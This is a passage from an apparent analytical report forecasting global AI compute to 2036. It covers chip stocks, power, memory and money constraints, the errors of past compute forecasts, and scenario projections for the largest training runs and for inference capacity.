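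If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five developers' share would be 51%. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have especially wide intervals because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, cloud customers and other work. The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and services such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media.

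OpenAI's computing power rose from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Anthropic's computing power may be growing faster still. According to You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising by 4× a year and OpenAI's by 3×, and each dollar buys more computing power every year.

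Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that together they start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grew by 4× a year and the world's stock by 3×, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the stock grew at its more recent rate of 2.5× a year, they would reach 80% in three years.

A training run can also grow by using a larger share of its developer's chips. Astra's 250,000 H100e would have been about a seventh of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. But developers also need chips for other work, and inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. If inference's share keeps growing, the largest runs could reach their limit while much of the world's compute still belongs to others.

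Progress wouldn't stop if training runs could no longer grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that the stock would keep growing for years even if annual spending on chips stayed flat, and chips and algorithms would continue to improve. But the growth of training compute would depend much more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

### AMD's projection of 10 yottaFLOPS

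In January 2026, AMD said that the world's AI compute had grown from 1 zettaFLOPS in 2022 to 100 zettaFLOPS in 2025, and that it would pass 10 yottaFLOPS within five years. AMD didn't specify the number format or which machines it had counted.

The figure for 2025 is well above what Epoch AI's data supports for dense 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI announced in January 2026 provide about 15 zettaFLOPS in dense BF16 and 30 in dense FP8. The later estimate of 20 million by the end of 2025 raises these totals to 20 and 40.

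Advertised peak ratings could explain the gap. NVIDIA rates Blackwell chips four times as high in sparse 4-bit arithmetic as in dense 8-bit. If Blackwell made up half of the 20 million H100e, that half would be rated at about 79 zettaFLOPS in sparse 4-bit. The other half would add about 20 zettaFLOPS in dense 8-bit, for a total of about 99. AMD may instead have included consumer graphics cards or chips from smaller makers in its count.

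The 2022 figure can be reached without such a generous rating. Epoch AI's list for that year, which covers NVIDIA's chips and a few weeks of Google's, totals 280,000 H100e, or 0.56 zettaFLOPS in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Chips from earlier years could plausibly bring the total to 1 zettaFLOPS. AMD's figure of hundredfold growth may therefore partly reflect a change of number format. Growth from 280,000 to 20 million H100e is 71-fold, and it would be smaller if the 2022 count included older chips.

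The starting level is more surprising than the projected growth. Going from 100 zettaFLOPS to 10 yottaFLOPS in five years requires growth of 2.5× a year, which matches the recent growth in chip sales. At that rate, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become about 1.95 billion by the end of 2030. The table shows what that stock would be rated at if it consisted entirely of Rubin chips (about 220 million).

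| Number format | Rated speed of the 2030 stock (yottaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 0.9 |
| FP8, dense | 3.9 |
| NVFP4, dense | 7.7 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 11 |

Only the sparse 4-bit rating exceeds AMD's 10 yottaFLOPS. The same chips and growth give a forecast of less than 1 yottaFLOPS when counted in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

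## What electricity, chip factories and money allow

At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, as at NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site, a world stock of 220 million Rubin chips in 2030 would need about 550 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to average about 114 gigawatts that year. More efficient chips would close part of that gap, but continuing the 5× trend in training compute to 2036 would take far more electricity, chips and money than the world produces.

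### How much power AI uses

AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Chip sales support this figure. By the end of 2025, customers had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which would use 28 GW at the 1.4 kW per chip of an H100 server. Newer chips need less power for the same speed, but cooling and other equipment add to the total.

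Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). That is an average of 55 GW, or about 1.7% of the world's electricity.

In November 2026 the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projected that data centres' electricity use would double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection assumes governments' stated policies and is slightly above the IEA's figure of 950 TWh from earlier that year. Natural gas would supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal would supply nearly half for AI data centres in China.

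Ostrovsky expects faster growth if recent trends continue. The power data centres need has roughly doubled every year, and at that pace AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. Running constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly 90% of the IEA's figure for all data centres worldwide. Electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year.

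The two forecasts partly measure different things. The IEA says that adding about 25 GW of AI servers a year would roughly match its central projection, yet average consumption in that projection rises by only about 11 GW a year. Operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, so capacity runs well ahead of consumption. The rest of the difference arises because Ostrovsky extends a trend, while the IEA thinks equipment shortages have made the more aggressive scenarios less likely.

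### Why power arrives later than the buildings

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, measured from the start of construction to the earliest date the site is likely to have reached a gigawatt. It infers that date from satellite images, permits and company statements. The other waiting times in the table come from the IEA.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
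|---|---|
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection, in many places | 5–10 years |

Total world electricity supply does not limit the growth of AI compute before 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects global demand to grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year, with data centres accounting for about 100 TWh of that.

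The shortage is local, because developers cluster large sites in a few regions. The *Outlook* finds that planned data centres in some of the main markets would need more power than those markets now use at their peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI sites account for 50 GW of planned demand, about as much as the United Kingdom uses at its peak.

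More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, storage and large users, are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that grids could take up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term with better equipment and more flexible connection rules. Flexibility would help data centres in particular. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US grids could find 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Operators have rarely done this so far, because it is technically difficult.

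Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for a one-gigawatt data centre. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for all buyers. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States.

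Large sites have kept growing despite these delays. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3× a year), while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year). The ratio of these rates implies that computing power per watt grew about 43% a year. This is close to the 40% annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency, so the two records are consistent.

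The largest data centres now need nearly 1 GW of power. If that kept doubling every 10 months, they would need 7 GW, the capacity of the largest US power plant, by early 2029. Ostrovsky expects developers to link several data centres with fibre-optic cable, because a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade.

### The 5× trend in terawatts

Starting from GPT-6 Astra, ten years of growth at 5× a year would give

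(9.4 × 10²⁶) × (9.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.2 × 10³³ FLOP in 2036.

Suppose the run takes three months, or 7.9 million seconds, and achieves 40% of Rubin's dense 4-bit rating of 35 petaFLOP/s. It then needs

(9.2 × 10³³) ÷ (7.9 × 10⁶) ÷ (0.4 × 3.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 83 billion chips,

or about ten for every person alive. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 208 terawatts. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, which is an average of 3.3 terawatts. This single run would need 64 times as much. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives 110 terawatts in 2035, which is still 34 times the world's 2025 average.

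The assumptions are favourable to the trend. Training with some layers in 16-bit arithmetic would probably achieve less than 20% of the 4-bit rating, which would double the number of chips and the power needed.

The table shows how much hardware efficiency would have to improve over today's Rubin site for the 2036 run to fit within various amounts of power.

| Power available to the run | Equivalent to | Efficiency gain needed | Gain per year over ten years |
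|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 terawatts | All the world's electricity in 2025 | 64× | 51% |
| 330 GW | A tenth of it | 640× | 91% |
| 100 GW | US AI data centres in 2030, on Ostrovsky's trend | 2,100× | 115% |
| 10 GW | One leading training run around 2030, on the same trend | 21,000× | 170% |

At the recent rate of 40% a year, efficiency would improve 29-fold and the run would need 7.2 terawatts. Stretching the run to nine months would cut the requirement to 2.4 terawatts, nearly three quarters of the world's average electricity use in 2025. The 640-fold gain in the second row is also almost twice the 340-fold gain still possible under the central estimate of the limit for CMOS chips.

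Past growth in compute depended less on power. According to Ostrovsky, the power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled each year, while compute has grown fivefold. Longer runs, more efficient chips and shorter number formats supplied the rest. If power kept doubling each year, a run that needed 10 GW in 2030 would need 640 GW by 2036, about a fifth of the world's average electric power in 2025.

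### Memory, packaging and wafers

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: processor dies cut from silicon wafers made with the most advanced processes, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, which lets the processor read them much faster than ordinary memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory stacks with very dense wiring. A shortage of any of the three delays the finished chip.

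Packaging limited chip output in 2025, according to the IEA. By early 2026, memory had become the main constraint. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

Demand grew partly because each system needs more memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have more than 1,000 by 2027, so equipping the same number of systems would take almost seven times as much memory. High-bandwidth memory also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to a figure from the manufacturer Micron cited by the IEA. A factory that switches to it makes less memory for phones and computers, which raises the price of that memory too.

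A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It reports that analysts think memory output can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then.

At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 25 GW would power 10 million Rubins, equivalent to 88 million H100s in dense 8-bit arithmetic or 40 million in dense 16-bit. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025. The table shows this annual increase growing 2.5× a year, converted to Rubins.

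| Year | New chips at 2.5× a year (million H100e) | As Rubins (million) | Power needed (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 4 | 9 |
| 2027 | 83 | 9 | 24 |
| 2028 | 208 | 24 | 59 |

Memory production is therefore just large enough for the trend in 2027 if most new chips are as efficient as Rubin. To stay on the trend in 2028, production would have to more than double, or chips would have to deliver more 8-bit speed from the same amount of memory. The ceiling for 2026 is lower than the table shows, because most of the chips sold so far this year are older models that need more power for the same speed.

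Ten million Rubins would need 20 million processor dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 60 dies of that size, so this would take about 330,000 wafers a year, or 28,000 a month, before allowing for defects. One large factory can process that many. At this scale, processor wafers therefore look less restrictive than memory, although makers of phones and other computers also compete for them. The 2036 run would need 83 billion Rubins, which would take about 2.8 billion wafers and, at 10 million chips a year, 8,300 years to make.

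Long construction times make fast growth risky for manufacturers, who could be left with unneeded factories if demand falls short. If sales of computing power grow 2.5× a year, a company that starts building a factory now has to plan for a market 6.25 times as large when it opens in two years. Faster chips supply part of that increase, but if 8-bit speed per die improves by 45% a year, as it did between the H100 and Rubin, the number of dies would still have to triple over the same period.

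Supplies of basic materials can also fail. Chipmakers use helium to cool equipment and prevent contamination. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Manufacturers have since relied on stocks and other suppliers, according to the IEA.

### What the cloud companies and laboratories spend

The largest cloud companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. The IEA puts their planned spending for 2026 at $715 billion, a rise of 75%, which exceeds annual investment in the US energy sector. The spending covers buildings and equipment of all kinds, but most of it goes to data centres.

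Until recently, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle could pay for expansion from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that their combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They are increasingly borrowing the difference. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects them to become some of the largest corporate borrowers.

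AI laboratories' compute budgets have grown faster than cloud companies' capital spending, though from a lower base. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Much of this money goes to cloud companies, so adding it to that capital spending would count some of the same chips twice.

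Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. Eastmoney reports that the *Outlook* puts worldwide investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030. Spread over five years, that total implies growth of about 12% a year. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) describes a Bank of America forecast of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, or 45% growth a year. If both of the bank's figures are annual, spending would pass the IEA's five-year total within three years. The cloud companies' plans for 2026 are closer to the bank's forecast.

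An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, according to the IEA, so the 25 GW of servers that memory production can support each year would cost $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Because memory is scarce, spending much more than that before 2028 would mostly raise prices, unless memory makers expand sooner than analysts expect.

### How many years each growth rate can last

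World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year in current dollars, spending that starts at S and grows by a factor of g each year reaches a share x of world output after

**years = log(x × 120 trillion ÷ S) ÷ log(g ÷ 1.05)**

The last row of the table assumes that a leading training run now costs $1 billion and applies the 3.5× growth in training costs shown on Epoch AI's dashboard.

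| Spending | Starting level per year | Growth per year | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, IEA's path | $565 billion (2025) | 1.12× | 12 | 38 | 49 |
| All data centres, Bank of America's path | $1 trillion | 1.45× | 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | $715 billion | 1.75× | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's compute | $40 billion | 4× | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
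| One leading training run | $1 billion | 3.5× | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Every row except the IEA's path reaches 10% of world output within eight years. The starting levels matter little at high growth rates. If a leading run cost only $100 million today, its cost would reach 10% of world output less than two years later than the table shows.

No one knows what share of world output investors would be willing to spend on computing. Spending on computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% of US output to 1.4% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so 1% of world output is plausible. A tenth would require much larger changes, because households and governments would have to give up other spending or AI would have to enlarge the economy. Even if the cloud companies' capital spending reached a tenth of world output in 2036, it would have grown only 27-fold, compared with 270-fold if it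 grew 75% a year.

Money rules out the 2036 run by an even wider margin than electricity does. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, 208 terawatts of data centres would cost $8,000 trillion to $10,000 trillion, or about 70 to 90 years of current world output.

### Whether the limits will recede

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably generate enough power. US generation hardly grew for decades, but demand hardly grew either, and flat electricity prices suggest suppliers had no reason to build. Electricity also costs AI companies little compared with chips. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of equipment for five years costs about $6,600, or 13% to 16% of what it cost to build. A developer could therefore pay twice the usual price for power without raising the total cost much.

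This is a good argument about price, but turbines and transmission lines take time to build, even when buyers will pay more. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, not AI chips, the real bottleneck. Li and Bye point to high-bandwidth memory instead. Both can be right, since a region may lack power for the chips it has while memory is short worldwide. Relieving one shortage would then raise output only until the other became the limit.

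The IEA sees the shortages mainly as a limit on the next few years. It argues that investment in factories and energy equipment, and more demanding uses of AI, could push electricity demand after 2030 above its central projection. The lead times of two to ten years support this view, because most are shorter than the decade that a forecast to 2036 covers.

Opinions about finance also differ. Campbell Hutcheson, who studied Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading developers. The main reason for optimism is revenue, which Ostrovsky reports has risen about tenfold a year at the fastest-growing AI company, much faster than the 4× growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

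The IEA puts more weight on investors' confidence, because companies can no longer fund the expansion from their own cash. Newer companies that rent out AI chips more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of those gains by February 2026. The market values of established cloud companies stagnated over the same months. Opposition from local residents is another risk. In the second quarter of 2025, it helped block or delay 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

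AI might ease these limits by designing more efficient chips or automating construction. Better designs would help soonest, since they can raise the output of existing factories. Automated construction would have to speed up every step, from making turbines to installing chipmaking equipment, because a site can't open until the slowest step is done.

If AI raised growth in world output to 30% a year, the cloud companies' capital spending could keep rising 75% a year for 9.5 years, instead of 5.5, before it reached a tenth of that output. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI's modelling, in which such transformative growth lets demand for compute and power keep rising well beyond 2030. The IEA expects a far smaller effect in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, where faster economic growth from AI adds only 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. This disagreement about how much AI-driven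 growth will raise demand matters more to a ten-year forecast than the length of today's grid queues.

Data centres in space would avoid the queues altogether. Google proposed one version, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025, in which solar-powered satellites would carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it would need about 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt. The 208 terawatts for the 2036 run would take about 510,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. Satellites would need the same memory and processors as data centres on the ground, so moving to orbit would not ease the chip shortage, and launching them could add to the cost.

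## Why ten-year projections miss, and a projection to 2036 built from its parts

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If that had continued, the largest run of September 2026 would have used almost half a million times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have been much closer so far, though several of their figures were too low. Projecting money, chips and training methods separately gives about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the largest run of 2036, roughly 1/2,000 of what growth of 5× a year would produce.

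### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered training runs from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero about 300,000 times as much, or 1.5 × 10²³. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, which is 107 months before Astra. Continuing the trend over that time gives

(1.5 × 10²³) × 2^(107 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 4.5 × 10³² FLOP.

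Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record for training compute grew by about 2.7× a year, not the 11.5× that the trend implies. The trend had already failed by May 2020, when GPT-3 was released. It implied that the record would by then be about 550 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, but GPT-3 used only twice as much.

Much of the earlier growth came from researchers learning to use hardware they could already buy. According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results over the next two years used 10 to 100. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought the absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

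The trend would have reached those limits in less than six years. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 and price-performance improved by 1.4× a year, spending had to grow by about 8× a year to sustain the trend and would have reached $1 trillion by early 2024.

OpenAI argued that the trend could last "several more years" and warned that past trends can't show how long growth will continue. It didn't forecast a decade of such growth, so the half-million-fold error applies only to projections that extended the trend to 2026.

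### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if compute kept growing by 4× a year. A run of that size would use 213 times Astra's compute. Reaching it would take growth of 3.5× a year from Astra to the end of 2030, or 5.1× a year to the start of 2030. The forecast could still prove correct, since recent growth would be roughly enough.

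Some inputs to Epoch AI's projection have already proved too low. Epoch AI assumed that chips' energy efficiency would improve by 28% a year and that training runs would lengthen by 20% a year, but it now estimates about 40% for both. It also expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW of capacity by 2030. The whole world had roughly that much at the start of 2026, according to the *Compute Forecast* accompanying Europe 2031's scenario. If Ostrovsky's trend continues, the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030.

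A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach it by the end of 2030, compute would have to grow 4.3× a year from Astra.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is more detailed, and enough time has passed to check it. It sets out the hardware assumptions behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The outcomes in the table come from Epoch AI, except for the late-2026 stock, which is extrapolated from recent growth in chip sales.

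| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million working |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million sold, at recent growth |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
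| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Yearly rate near $45 billion by May (Anthropic) |
| Largest training run, finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, the largest known) |

Dean's projections for chips and money were close, and where they missed, they were too low. The training run he projected was eight times too large, and still more than four times the size of Astra, which came out seven months later. He assumed about 650,000 H100e would run for eight months at 30% of their 16-bit rating. Astra may have used 250,000 H100e for about 109 days at 40%.

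Dean also assumed that the leading company would put 40% of its compute into training runs. But according to Epoch AI, inference and research experiments have taken up most of OpenAI's compute, leaving less for final training runs. There may be larger runs that nobody has disclosed. Even so, the world's stock of chips looks easier to forecast than one company's decision about how to use them. Factories and data centres take years to build, so much of the next two years' supply is already visible.

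### How an error in the growth rate compounds

If a forecaster starts from a figure that is three times too high, the result is three times too high however long the forecast runs. An error in the growth rate gets worse every year. Over T years, the ratio between the highest and lowest results is

**spread = (highest growth rate ÷ lowest growth rate)^T**

Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year for training compute becomes a 58-fold spread after ten years. When Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the growth of new computing capacity from 3.3× to 2.5× a year, the implied growth over a decade fell 16-fold. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) put the doubling time of OpenAI's trend at 3.5 months instead of 3.4, which halves the projected compute after ten years.

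Extending a fitted trend applies the same growth rate every year, so an error in that rate repeats each year and doesn't cancel. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel. The spread in logarithms would then grow with the square root of time, and the range would be 3.6-fold instead of 58-fold.

### Why fitted intervals are too narrow

A summary of Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for the 3.3× growth rate. The later estimate of 2.5×, which uses data starting in 2024 instead of 2022, falls outside that interval. A fitted interval reflects how well a line fits the chosen data, but not how much the estimate would change with different data.

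Extrapolation also assumes that the process behind the trend stays the same. OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. A forecaster in 2012 who extended that rate, with half a century of data to support it, would have predicted only a sevenfold increase by the time of AlphaGo Zero, about 1/40,000 of the actual increase. Chip sales also broke from their earlier trend when they surged after ChatGPT's release.

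One-time gains, such as those from tensor cores, shorter number formats and longer training runs, also steepened past trends. A fitted line projects them forward as if they could happen again.

Choosing record-setting models can also distort a trend. These models are often unusually large for their time, so a projection that starts from one, such as AlphaGo Zero, starts too high. Missing data can make the starting point too low, because OpenAI could include only models whose developers had published enough detail.

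Finally, what the unit measures may change over the forecast period. A raw count of operations, which OpenAI also used, rises when developers move to lower-precision numbers. Europe 2031 measures AI compute in gigawatts, which gives China about 11.5% of the world total. China's share is about 5% when measured in H100e, because its chips use more power for the same work. A forecast in gigawatts also leaves out gains in energy efficiency.

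### The world's stock of AI chips in 2036

The projection below is this report's own calculation, not a published forecast, and has low, middle and high cases. It uses chips' dense 16-bit ratings throughout, so that the effect of shorter formats can be applied later as a separate factor. It starts from about 50 million H100e, or 50 zettaFLOP/s, at the end of 2026.

Spending starts at $1 trillion a year. After inflation, it stays at that level in the low case, grows by 12% a year in the middle case, the rate implied by the IEA's investment path, and grows by 26% a year in the high case. If world output grows by 3% a year, AI spending in 2036 would be 0.6%, 1.9% or 6.3% of world output. A collapse in investment could produce results below the low case.

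The low case assumes that price-performance grows 1.2× a year, close to the recent improvement in NVIDIA's 16-bit speed per die. The middle case uses 1.3×, Epoch AI's rough figure for the historical improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips. The high case uses 1.41×, the rate measured for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which includes the gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

The stock also depends on how long chips stay in use. If they last five years and yearly purchases of computing power grow by a factor of G, then

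**stock = latest year's purchases × (1 − G⁻⁵) ÷ (1 − 1/G)**

At the recent growth of 2.5× a year, the stock equals about 1.65 years of purchases. When growth is slower, older chips make up more of the stock. In the middle case, the annual growth factor G is 1.12 × 1.3 = 1.46, and the stock equals 2.7 years of purchases, 1.6 times as many as at the recent growth rate.

| Factor by which each input grows, 2026–2036 | Low | Middle | High |
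|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | 1 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Price-performance at 16 bits | 6.2 | 13.8 | 31 |
| Older chips still in use | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| **World's stock of AI compute** | **13** | **70** | **410** |
| Stock in 2036 (yottaFLOP/s, 16-bit, dense) | 0.67 | 3.5 | 20 |

The middle case grows 1.53× a year, well below the recent 2.5×. The same chips would total about 31 yottaFLOP/s instead of 3.5 if rated in dense 4-bit arithmetic, using Rubin's ratio between formats.

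If a kilowatt of AI data centre capacity still costs about $45,000, the three stocks would need roughly 110, 280 and 740 GW of power, or 3%, 8% and 23% of the world's average electricity use in 2025. The high case would therefore need a very large expansion of power supply.

### The largest training run in 2036

The size of the largest run also depends on what share of the chip stock it uses, for how long and how efficiently. Astra used perhaps 1.25% of the chips that existed in early 2026. The low case keeps that share, while the high case uses 15%, which a very successful developer might reach. The longest run in the projection lasts 8.6 months, the best length in Epoch AI's analysis.

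The gains from number formats are the speed limits calculated earlier. The low case uses the limit for FP8 training on a B200. The middle and high cases use the limits for 4-bit training on Rubin, with the sensitive layers in BF16 for the middle case and in FP8 for the high case.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's stock | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5% | 15% |
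| Length of run | 109 days | 109 days | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| Utilisation (16-bit rating) | 40% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute at fixed 16-bit precision (FLOP) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 3.5 × 10³¹ |
| Gain from shorter formats | – | 1.9 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| **Training compute, all formats counted equally (FLOP)** | **9.4 × 10²⁶** | **4.5 × 10²⁸** | **4.4 × 10³⁰** | **2.6 × 10³²** |
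| Growth per year from Astra | – | 1.5× | 2.3× | 3.5× |

Extending the trend of 5× a year from Astra gives 9.2 × 10³³ FLOP, about 35 times the high case. Even growth of 4× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's fitted interval, gives nearly four times the high case, which uses generous assumptions for every input.

The three runs would still cost about $4 billion, $60 billion and $700 billion if each is charged for its share of the chips' five-year life. The middle run would occupy data centres that cost around $630 billion to build.

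Latency, the time signals take to pass through a model's layers and between chips, could limit the larger runs even if developers had enough chips. Developers can compensate by processing more data in each training step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data helps less. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that latency would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP on the GPU systems of the time. The middle run falls within that range, and the high run exceeds it.

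Training data is the other limit. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. In that calculation the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the middle run would ideally use about 13,000 trillion. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, including images, audio and video. Developers could also repeat data, generate more with AI, or use reinforcement learning, which needs less human text. The high run would ideally use about 100,000 trillion tokens, so it depends on these methods working at very large scale.

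### Inference capacity in 2036

Inference capacity depends on the world's whole stock of AI compute, not any single developer's share. The table starts with half of that compute serving users, roughly the split at OpenAI in 2025, and this rises to 60% in the middle case and 75% in the high case. Utilisation falls by 30% in the low case, as agents with long contexts put more strain on memory, and doubles in the high case, with better software, more memory and faster links.

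Many operators already use 4-bit formats for inference, so the remaining gain is smaller than in training. The middle case allows a twofold gain, which is about the increase in the ratio of 4-bit to 16-bit speed from the B200 to Rubin.

| Factor by which each input grows, 2026–2036 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's stock of AI compute | 13 | 70 | 410 |
| Share used for inference | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
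| Utilisation | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Shorter formats | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **World inference capacity** | **9** | **170** | **3,700** |
| Growth per year | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.3× |

The middle case may be too low for agents. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI's inference index showed to mid-2026, capacity would grow 170-fold in less than three and a half years. The switch away from H100s inflated that rate, but Rubin could bring another large gain. The table also measures computation rather than finished tasks, and more efficient models could do much more with the same capacity.

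### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input at a time changes from its low value to its high value while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Effect on largest training run | Effect on inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock | 12× | 1.5× |
| Spending | 7.5× | 7.5× |
| Price-performance | 4.1× | 4.1× |
| Shorter formats | 4.0× | 3× |
| Length of run | 2.4× | – |
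| Utilisation | 1.7× | 2.9× |

The projection for the largest training run depends most on the share of the world's chips that one developer commits, which Dean's otherwise accurate forecast got wrong, while the projection for inference depends most on spending. Chip design gets most of the attention in long-range forecasts but changes either result by only a factor of about four.

The low and high training runs differ almost 6,000-fold because all six inputs take their low values in one and their high values in the other. If the inputs varied independently, most of the extremes would cancel and the range would be about 50-fold, from roughly 6 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. But they aren't independent, because very profitable AI would raise spending and also let a few companies buy a larger share of the chips. So a realistic range is wider than 50-fold, though probably much narrower than 6,000-fold.

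### Published forecasts of a slowdown

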